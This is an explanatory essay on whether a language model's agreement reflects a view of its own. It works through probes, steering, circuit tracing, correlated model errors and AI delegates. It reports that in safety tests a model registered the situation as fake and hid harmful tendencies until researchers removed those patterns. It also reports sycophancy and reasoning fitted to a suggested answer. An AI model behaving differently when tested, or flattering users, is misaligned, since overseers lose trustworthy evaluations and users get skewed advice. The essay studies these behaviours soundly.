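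A prompt containing an expert's description of the correct legal steps raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve the predictions, which were right 77 per cent of the time with the expert's steps and 82 per cent without them, a difference of one case. Someone who always predicted a violation would also have been right 77 per cent of the time. Across all the scored assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08. Assessments that led to a correct prediction averaged 4.27, and the others 4.20.

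One of the cases concerned a Turkish prisoner's access to printed material. The court accepted that photocopies are riskier than published books because staff can't check large numbers of pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's reasoning followed the standard legal steps but left out this practical point.

The study is too small to rule out a modest link. With 60 scored assessments, a correlation of 0.08 fits a true value from about −0.18 to 0.33, and the scores were bunched near the top of the scale. A model can also reason well and still disagree with a court. But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports a compatible result from a different kind of test, in which unfaithful reasoning had no consistent association with wrong answers. So even if the model is right about the car plan and gives Ana's reasons in more detail than she could, this doesn't show that it used those reasons to reach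 its answer.

### The dispute over Centaur

Psychologists are having a larger version of this argument about a model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a version of Llama on text records of 160 psychological experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

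Centaur predicts people's choices very well. Even *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, acknowledges that it beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Its predictions also held up for participants who were not in the training data. Binz and colleagues argue that such a model can help psychologists develop theories of the mind, and they include a case study of how it could.

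Critics object to treating a model that predicts people's choices as an explanation of how people make them. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues treat Centaur's success at replicating behaviour as a sign that it shares some of the mechanisms of human thought. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Any serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one, because it can fit almost any data with statistical regularities. It has about 7,000 adjustable numbers for every choice in its training data.

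However, a prediction can be useful without copying the process behind what it predicts. Musslick (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. But he concludes that Centaur isn't yet a reliable stand-in for human participants either. Predicting a person's next choice is easier than producing a realistic series of choices, because the person's real earlier choices can guide the prediction.

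Centaur's errors support the critics. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the dispute for *Science*, describes complaints that it recalls far too many digits and responds faster than any human could. People forget digits because their memory is limited, but Centaur has no such limit unless it learns to imitate one. More data from memory experiments might teach it to forget when a person would, which would make its answers look more human. Orr and colleagues could still object that it would have learned the opposite pattern just as readily.

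## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

Anyone who runs an open model can record every number it computes while it answers Ana, but nobody can make such a complete record of what happens in Ben's brain. If her tests with different askers, new evidence and trade-offs still leave two explanations for why the model said yes, those numbers may help her choose between them.

### How a truth probe works

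To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences that are plainly true or plainly false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). They run the model on each sentence and save its activations at one layer. They then train the probe on these activations and the labels "true" and "false", not on the sentences themselves. If the probe labels new sentences correctly from their activations, the activations contain something that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim she is considering.

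Suppose a layer had only two units instead of thousands, and true sentences raised the first by 2 and the second by 1 on average. A linear probe multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the units also vary for reasons unrelated to truth, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. If these variations are independent, the best weights are each unit's average increase divided by its variance, which gives 0.5 and 1. The probe should then rely mainly on the second unit, although truth has a larger effect on the first.

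### What a probe may pick up instead

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences very well. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The probes may have detected that "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together, which is equally true in the negated sentence.

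Researchers can easily add negations to the training data. Separating truth from being widely believed or easy to check online is much harder, because nearly all the settled facts they can train on have these properties too.

This is a serious problem for Ana. Herrmann and Levinstein say that researchers can't test a probe's accuracy on contested claims such as "humans have free will", and whether the centre should close is also contested. A probe trained on geography and chemistry would still give a reading for her sentence. But a reading of "true" could mean that the model favours the closure, or only that it has registered that most articles about such plans support them.

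The model may also represent opinions that it doesn't share. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes on the attention heads of a small model, Mistral-7B. These heads move information between tokens. Probes on some of them could identify what a character in a story believed with more than 75 per cent accuracy. So once Ana has told the assistant what she thinks, its activations may well contain her opinion, whatever its own view is.

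A probe can even do better than the model's answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts events. Such models can be accurate but poorly calibrated. For example, the events they call 80 per cent likely might happen only 60 per cent of the time. Probes on the model's activations gave substantially better calibration. This doesn't show that the model itself held the better forecast, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may combine information that the model never combines.

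### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. A state that marked "Paris is in France" as false would fail here.
- Coherence: the state should respect logic and ignore differences of wording. It would fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false.
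- Uniformity: one way of reading the state should work across subjects. A state that tracked truth about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would fail.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output. The state would fail if researchers could reverse it without affecting anything the model wrote.

Meeting one criterion is not enough. A record of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a record of what is true, so we can't tell them apart by coherence alone. Accuracy alone is not enough either, because the probes that failed on negations had looked very accurate on the original sentences.

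Early evidence on uniformity was mixed. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found cases in which the direction that separated true from false was different for positive and negative statements about cities. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The paper concludes that, on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, models can have attitudes such as belief.

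This is good evidence that large models have some belief-like states, but much weaker evidence about any view on the car plan. Zare applied the same criteria to emotion-like states in models and found no direct equivalent of accuracy, because those states have no standard of correctness. Ana's question has a similar difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a uniform truth representation would let researchers read beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the right answer. That might work for a forecast of next year's pollution, but extending it to what a city *ought* to do is a bigger step that would need its own evidence.

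### Changing a state to see what follows

Use is easier to test on Ana's question, because the test doesn't require a correct answer. Researchers change the state and check whether the model's answers and choices change as they would if it had changed its mind. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test on real models. They asked whether a statement was true, swapped the internal pattern for truth with the one for falsehood, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed.

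Suppose researchers find a state inside the model that seems to mark "closing the centre to cars would cut pollution" as true, and they reverse it. If the state works as a belief, the model should predict dirtier air after the closure and recommend the plan less often. It should still answer that fewer cars make streets safer. If the model instead starts to answer no to every question, the state probably controls agreement in general. If nothing changes, the model may contain the information without using it.

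Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took factual questions that three open models had answered wrongly and pushed the models' activations towards a pattern for "unknown", which is something like doubt. On questions where a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, "I don't know" became 18 to 44 percentage points more common. Where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Doubt would affect people similarly, since a little of it is enough to stop someone who is already unsure from answering. However, simply making the words "I don't know" more likely might also displace weakly held answers first.

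An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the direction that best reads a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker found that the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truth or sentiment). They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could score better just by disrupting the model more. The best direction for changing a concept lay closer to the plain difference between averages. In the example with two units, researchers should read truth with the weights 0.5 and 1, but push the activations in a direction closer to 2 and 1.

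The network may also undo the change. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), edits in the second half of a network usually lasted, but later layers largely undid many of the edits made earlier. So if an early edit leaves the model's "yes" answer unchanged, the model may still have been using the edited state.

### Adding 36 and 59

Interventions can also help show how a model reached an answer. Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, describe a two-step approach. Researchers first identify features, which are patterns in the activations that people can interpret, such as one that appears when a number ends in 9. Then they trace circuits, the routes by which features affect one another and the output. They do this in a network that imitates the original but has fewer active parts.

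In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to produce a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to produce a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

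When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Nothing in the circuit matched this account. Claude had learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it had learned to do sums through the adjustment of its weights, so the method it describes need not be the one it uses.

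The researchers also checked that the model used the last-digit feature. The same feature was active when Claude was about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

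Suppose Ana adds 36 and 59 on paper, carrying the 1. She and Claude give the same answer and the same explanation, but only Ana's explanation describes the method actually used. They would also tend to make different mistakes. If Claude's rough path were badly off, Claude might answer 85 or 105. Ana would get 85 if she forgot to carry the 1, but she would hardly ever get 105. If she did the sum in her head, though, she too might round the numbers first and then say she carried the 1, and nobody could trace the circuits in her brain to check.

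The same research includes a case closer to the car plan. The researchers asked Claude for a cosine it couldn't work out directly and suggested an answer. The circuit indicated that Claude had fitted its steps to the suggested answer instead of calculating one. If a similar trace showed that Ana's hope for a yes had produced the model's point about cleaner air, she would know that the model reached its verdict before its reason.

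However, these are case studies of short problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the features they find explain only part of what the model does. Tracing an opinion on a car ban would probably involve far more features than tracing a sum, and there would be no correct answer to help interpret them.

### Traits and unspoken words

Anthropic's persona vectors describe a model's general manner, not the steps behind one answer. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers have a model answer the same questions with instructions to flatter the user and with instructions not to, then subtract the average activations for the second set of answers from those for the first. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model flatter people more. The vector's strength in the activations just before a reply begins also helps predict how flattering the reply will be.

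If this pattern were weak when Ana asked a neutral question but strong after she said she wanted the centre closed, she would have reason to distrust the second yes. But the pattern wouldn't show what the model thinks about cars, because Ben can want to please Ana and also sincerely agree with her.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for words that a model is ready to use but hasn't written. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they calculate which change in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They average the result over a thousand varied texts, which helps them find a concept that the model could mention in many contexts rather than just a pattern that leads to the next word in one.

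In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the readout. When they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. They repeated the test with many concepts, splitting the activations for each into the part their method captures and the rest. The captured part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

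The readout can also reveal something unrelated to the text the model is writing. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the readout. After assistant training, "fictional" appeared when Claude played a character other than itself. When the researchers began Claude's reply with words that went against its preferences, the word "but" appeared.

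This could help distinguish holding a view from performing one. Suppose the pattern for "fictional" appears whenever the assistant answers as Ana's twin, but not when it gives its own opinion of the car plan. That would be some evidence that the assistant is performing when it says yes as the twin, but not when it speaks for itself. The evidence would be stronger if removing the pattern changed how the model behaved in the role.

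Finding single words inside a model is not enough to identify its beliefs. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* describes his argument that researchers need to identify a system's attitudes as well as its active concepts. The concept "war" might be active because a system believes a war is happening or because it is trying to start one. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that recorded, for example, that a chess program wants to win and gives a certain move an 80 per cent chance of winning. No current method can produce such a log.

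A word's absence from the readout doesn't prove much either. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, Claude used the right tense even though "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear once they asked Claude when the events took place. So Ana's stated preference could influence the model's answer without appearing in the readout.

### What would a comparison with Ana need?

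Suppose researchers found a state in the model that worked like a belief that the centre should close. To show that Ana has a matching state, they would need to find a candidate in her brain, work out how the two correspond, and check that they have similar effects.

Researchers can attempt this between two models. Sadeghi and Becker gave pairs of models the same neutral texts and used the activations to fit a map from one model to the other. They then used the map to transfer probes and steering directions. The transferred probes achieved 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The steering directions kept less of their effect than the probes kept of their performance in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. So researchers may be able to read a concept in the same way in two models without being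 able to change it in the same way. They could not run the steering part of the test on Ana, because nobody can push one of her beliefs towards false and watch what she does.

Brain recordings allow a cruder comparison. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) took recordings of people reading or listening to language and fitted formulas that predicted the brain activity from a model's activations. They then tested the predictions on new material. In some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that was predictable given the noise in the recordings.

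Such scores may come partly from how researchers split their data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) looked at studies that randomly assigned sentences to training and testing. Brain signals change slowly, so two sentences from the same passage tend to have similar recordings whatever they mean. With this kind of split, a simple measure of the time between recordings predicted them better than language models did.

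Even a perfect score would not show that a model shares Ana's opinion, because these studies measure how people process language. The taxi driver also understands the sentence "the centre should close to cars", so a model could predict his brain's response to it as well as hers.

The same problem affects comparisons between the overall organisation of a model and that of a brain. Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes some information available to many specialised processes at once. They acknowledge important differences, including that the brain's workspace relies on loops of activity, while a language model passes information forward through its layers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss how far the comparison goes. If the theory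 is right, supporters and opponents of the car plan all have a workspace, so finding one in a model would not show whether the model supported the plan.

Models with matching outputs can also be organised differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture. People had bred some on a website by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. The researchers trained others in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but in one of the bred networks, changing a single weight opened and closed the mouth of a skull. Similar changes to its trained counterpart distorted the picture in less meaningful ways. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may also have fractured and tangled representations, which could make it harder for them to generalise and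 keep learning.

That is still a hypothesis about language models. But if it is right, a model could give all of Ana's answers on the consultation form and then change in odd ways when it learned something new. News about cleaner delivery vans might change Ana's view on delivery hours but not on night buses, while the model's answers changed on both.

Looking inside a model is therefore more useful for telling whether it holds a view or is performing one than for telling whether it thinks what a particular person thinks. Researchers can compare the same network when it is playing a role and when it isn't, or before and after Ana reveals her preference, without knowing anything about her brain.

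### Can internal evidence stand without behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods are too fragile to establish beliefs on their own, partly because researchers find what they look for. Probes on Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether the labels were "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that models' internal representations of other people's beliefs were themselves brittle when the prompt changed, although targeted edits could correct wrong inferences.

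Their main worry concerns acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Ben may doubt that the council will ever close the centre but order café tables as though it will, because a late order would make him miss the summer. His acceptance guides what he does and fits with many of his other plans, and people can accept claims about any subject, so acceptance might meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. We can tell acceptance from belief by changing the stakes. If the tables became much more expensive, Ben might stop planning for the closure even though he had learned nothing new about how likely it was. A probe trained on true and false sentences isn't designed to detect this difference.

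Friedman and Duede want researchers to start by studying behaviour in varied conditions. For a language model, that means varying, for example, its instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Their example comes from research on electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field around their bodies. Scientists had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body, until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey affect only a small area. When they switched to signals that did the same, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

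Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside models because they think behaviour provides too little evidence about them. They point out that researchers can't learn a model's beliefs by offering it bets, since it can't receive the money and may not want it. That argument seems weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have used hypothetical bets successfully with the strongest models.

But the same behaviour can still have different explanations. An assistant told to play a supporter of the car plan could answer all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts consistently, and anyone using their method would infer a degree of belief that belonged only to the role. Asking more questions might not reveal the role if the model never drops it.

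Gurnee and colleagues report a case where looking inside the model helped with this kind of problem. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, the model could show harmful tendencies that its ordinary behaviour had concealed, so someone who had looked only at its original answers might have judged it safe.

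Friedman and Duede, who don't reject internal methods altogether, could rightly reply that this finding is convincing only because the model's behaviour changed. But the researchers had to look inside the model to know which change to make. Behavioural and internal evidence help with different parts of Ana's question. If the model answers yes to supporters and opponents alike, and its choices fit that answer, she has good evidence of a stable pattern. A probe or an edit could then help to show whether the model is expressing its own view or playing a role. That would require access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the best-known assistants don't usually give their users.

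## For which purposes does the difference matter?

A model that agrees with Ana may echo her, weigh things differently or have no view of its own. Whether this matters depends on what she wants to use its agreement for. Someone could ask why she should care, since the model gives good answers, many of which she would give herself, and people have always managed without inspecting the minds of those who agree with them.

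### Routine answers

Suppose Ana wants help with the dull parts of the consultation form, such as how often she visits the centre and whether she would like more benches. She needs only an output match. It doesn't matter whether the model has a view about benches, just as it didn't matter that the decision trees in Park and colleagues' study had no beliefs. She can read thirty completed answers in a few minutes and simply correct any that are wrong.

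The objection is right about this use, as long as the questions resemble ones she has already checked the model on. If the council proposes to pay for the benches by closing a bus stop in the poorer district, the model's earlier success with benches is little evidence that it will get this question right. The main risk is that she won't notice that the question is different, because the model will fill in that box just as it fills in the others.

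### Agreement as evidence

Ana may instead want to know whether she is right about something that can eventually be checked, such as whether the closure would cut pollution in the centre within a year. Suppose that she and an adviser each get 70 per cent of such yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on 49 (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and both wrong on 9, so they will agree on 58. When the adviser agrees with Ana, her chance of being right therefore rises from 70 to about 84 per cent (49 of the 58).

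Now suppose the adviser simply repeats Ana's answer 60 per cent of the time and thinks independently otherwise. When Ana is right, the adviser agrees 88 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7). When she is wrong, it still agrees 72 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). Her chance of being right, given that they agree, is:

(0.7 × 0.88) ÷ (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.72) ≈ 0.74

Agreement is now worth 4 percentage points instead of 14. If the adviser always repeated her, it would be worth nothing.

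Disagreement from either adviser, however, lowers Ana's chance of being right to 50 per cent, because an adviser that contradicts her can't be repeating her answer. If she suspects that a model flatters her, she should therefore take its disagreement much more seriously than its agreement.

This calculation doesn't require the adviser to have beliefs. A thermometer has none, but it can confirm Ana's guess that her daughter has a fever. Of the four readings, confirmation needs only an output match, but the adviser must also be reliable and reach the answer independently of Ana. A closer match can make the confirmation worse. A model that shared all of Ana's reasons would go wrong wherever those reasons misled her, and a perfect twin would agree with her whether she was right or not, so a well-informed stranger would give her a better second opinion.

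Ben may not be independent either. Ana has been talking about the plan since spring, and he may have taken his view from her. Or they may both have taken it from the same article in the local newspaper, in which case their agreement adds no evidence beyond the article itself. Ana can ask Ben what he has read. She can ask the model a neutral question in a fresh conversation, as in the tests for sycophancy, but this only prevents it from copying her. The newspaper article may still be in its training text or search results.

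These percentages don't apply to whether the centre *should* close, because nobody can say how often Ana is right about such questions. An adviser's agreement might still reassure her that she hasn't missed an obvious objection, provided the adviser would have mentioned one.

### Several models that agree

If Ana asked several companies' models, they might still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

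When models make the same mistakes, it is a problem for anyone who relies on a majority vote of their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent. Some wrong options are tempting, and they might fool people in the same way.

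The problem persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

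Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, the result is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. If Ana kept adding models with the same correlation, the result would never exceed 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.56).

As Hossain and colleagues point out, this number measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Eleven models, some strong and some weak, counted as 3.8 judges because the weak ones made different mistakes. Yet on these pairs their majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three strong models (93.3 per cent). On a second set of pairs, the mixed group did better. Ana therefore has to consider both how reliable and how independent her advisers are.

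People's errors are also correlated, but perhaps less than models' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

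The human estimate may be too high. To make it, Kohli drew answers at random from all those people gave to each question, which hides any tendency for particular people, such as two friends who read the same newspaper, to be wrong on the same questions. The human majority also defined the correct answer, which could favour people over models.

The same pattern appears in forecasting, which is closer to Ana's question about pollution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. Spiro cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though on different questions. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three recent models diagnosed pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring and agreed with one another more than with the human reference.

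So once Ana has asked one good model about pollution, a second and third will usually add less than she might expect. Measurements from a city that has already closed its centre would probably add more.

The objector could say that all this is about independence, not whether the adviser is a model or a man, and that is largely true. Ben's agreement counts for more than the model's only if he is more reliable or reached his view more independently.

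### Handing over a decision

Ana delegates a decision because she won't be there when the question comes up, and it may be one she has never considered. She therefore needs a model whose dispositions match hers, at least for the kinds of decision she delegates.

Doctors face a severe version of this problem when a patient can no longer decide about treatment. Under the standard of substituted judgment, someone close to the patient tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that those who do often leave instructions that don't cover the situation. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that relatives rarely get more than 68 per cent of such choices right.

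*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails and medical records, to predict the patient's choice. Earp and colleagues hoped the model would be more accurate than relatives and ease some of the strain on relatives. In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype.

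The nearest thing to a trial used conventional machine learning instead of a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best predictions were right 70.6 per cent of the time, and all three models did better than participants' own partners. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation, since that determines how often always guessing the more common answer would be right.

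In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani argues that a prediction of what a patient would want should not only be accurate but also rest on her own values rather than on what similar people tend to choose. If the patient's writings reveal what she wanted, her family should read them, because they can see when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking. That information is lost when a model is trained on the writings. If her writings don't reveal what she wanted, the model will still produce an answer, possibly in her style, and her family may not realise that it came from general patterns in the population. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would show the family the patient's statements, with their dates and sources, and leave the decision to them and the doctors.

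This argument seems to overlook wishes that can be inferred only by combining several pieces of evidence. Ana may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have written about her father's last months, her dread of hospitals and her hope of seeing her daughter grow up. A close friend could infer something about her wishes from all that, and a model might too. Park and colleagues' interviews also provided a basis for inferring many more answers than they contained.

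But a choice about life support is more like a dilemma than a survey question, and Su and colleagues found that an hour-long interview made no measurable difference to predictions about dilemmas. Marchegiani's warning about plausible guesses may therefore apply to the decisions families would most want help with.

Other critics say that a model can't respect a patient's wishes unless it understands her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means, and that a model may understand in some senses without feeling that it grasps the point. There is a good case that delegation doesn't require a model to share Ana's beliefs. Her devout sister might correctly refuse a treatment on Ana's behalf that she would accept for herself. The sister has to know how Ana would choose, but she needn't share the beliefs behind the choice. Likewise, a model only needs to choose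 for Ana what Ana would choose for herself, including in cases nobody has tried.

Even a perfect record of Ana's present wishes might not show what she would want later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Such changes limit relatives' predictions as much as a machine's. Researchers also can't ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction was right, so Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, using hypothetical cases.

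They also mention a more modest use, in which the model drafts instructions while the person can still correct them. Ana could fill in her consultation form the same way. If she reads and changes the draft before sending it, the answers are hers, and the model needs to match her only well enough to save her time.

### Delegates that vote

Some proposals would let a model act for a citizen more often. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) compares an AI delegate to a lawyer, who represents a client's interests and can work through technical material for her. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives also deliberate on people's behalf. A list of Ana's opinions would not be enough for that, because her representative would have to change its position when she would change hers.

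Ana might reasonably want such a delegate. If she has no time to fill in the form, the council will hear only from people who do, and even a mediocre twin could represent her better than no response. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) says that a twin must first represent a citizen's preferences accurately enough, and it tests whether twins can recover people's preferences on proposals those people have not yet judged.

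Even twins that predict each citizen's vote with high accuracy can change the result if their errors favour one side. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on the car plan through twins, and 5,200 of them oppose it. If the twins get 5 per cent of the people on each side wrong, 260 opponents count as supporters and 240 supporters as opponents. The plan still loses, by 5,180 votes to 4,820. If the twins instead get 5 per cent of opponents wrong but make no mistakes about supporters, the plan wins by 5,060 votes to 4,940, although the twins make about half as many errors.

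Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers were skewed in consistent directions, so one-sided errors are a realistic concern. Relatives who filled in each other's forms would also make many mistakes, but would be less likely to all make the same one. A city would therefore need to check the errors of all the twins together, because no citizen could detect a shared skew by checking only her own twin.

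### Agreeing to do something together

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to speak in support of the plan at the next council meeting. If Ben stays at home, Ana will be angry and their friends will hear about it. If he changes his mind, he owes her an explanation. If he speaks, he may lose the taxi drivers as customers at his café. His promise matters to Ana partly because he would face consequences for breaking it, and because it gives her a right to complain if he does.

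A model that agrees with Ana takes none of these risks, whichever of the four readings is true of it. Even matching Ana in every disposition would not make it owe her anything. She needs somebody who will answer for the view, as in the account of belief as a commitment.

Some developers publish accounts of the values they want their models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents give Ana a standard to hold the company to, which she doesn't have for Ben because he has never published anything similar. If a developer writes that its model should not flatter people, and the model flatters her, she can point to the document, and the company has a reputation to protect.

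But such a document mostly describes how a model should behave in general. It doesn't commit the company to the car plan, and training may still fail to achieve an aim that the company has written down. The company can also revise the document or retire the model without consulting Ana. She may be able to hold the company responsible for the model's conduct, but she can't expect it to support her at the council meeting.

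Responsibility for conduct is often enough. Ana relies on the bus timetable because the bus company answers for it, and the bus itself doesn't have to promise anything. Similarly, if the city hired a firm to run voting delegates, it could write an acceptable error rate and a penalty into the contract. Such responsibility falls short only when Ana wants an ally, because a reliable service from someone who doesn't share the commitment can't replace Ben. Ben may not be much of an ally either, though, if he agreed casually and had forgotten by morning.

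### When Ana's view came from the model

So far, Ana has had her own view before asking. Suppose instead that she had never thought about cars in the centre, asked the model, and adopted its answer. The model now "thinks what she thinks" because she took the thought from it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading, and they set three conditions for it:

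- The model's output helped to cause the belief, and did more than remind the person of something.
- The person reasons from the belief or acts on it, for example by signing a petition.
- The belief lasts and goes on guiding what the person thinks and does.

They contrast this with delegating the research, where Ana asks the model for the arguments on both sides and then makes up her own mind. She hands over some work but keeps the judgement. If she supports the plan mainly because the model does, she also hands over part of the judgement.

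In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a model where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and he keeps shopping there until he and others see him as "posh", although ALDI would have suited his own views better. He may only have picked up a shopping habit. A clearer example of adopting a belief is their case of a citizen who asks a model whether a policy is justified and then repeats its framing to other people.

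When agreement is used as evidence, it doesn't matter whether the person copied the model or the model copied the person. If Ana takes her view from the model and asks it again a month later, its agreement gives her no further evidence. If Ben also takes his view from the model, all three will agree, but their answers will come from one source.

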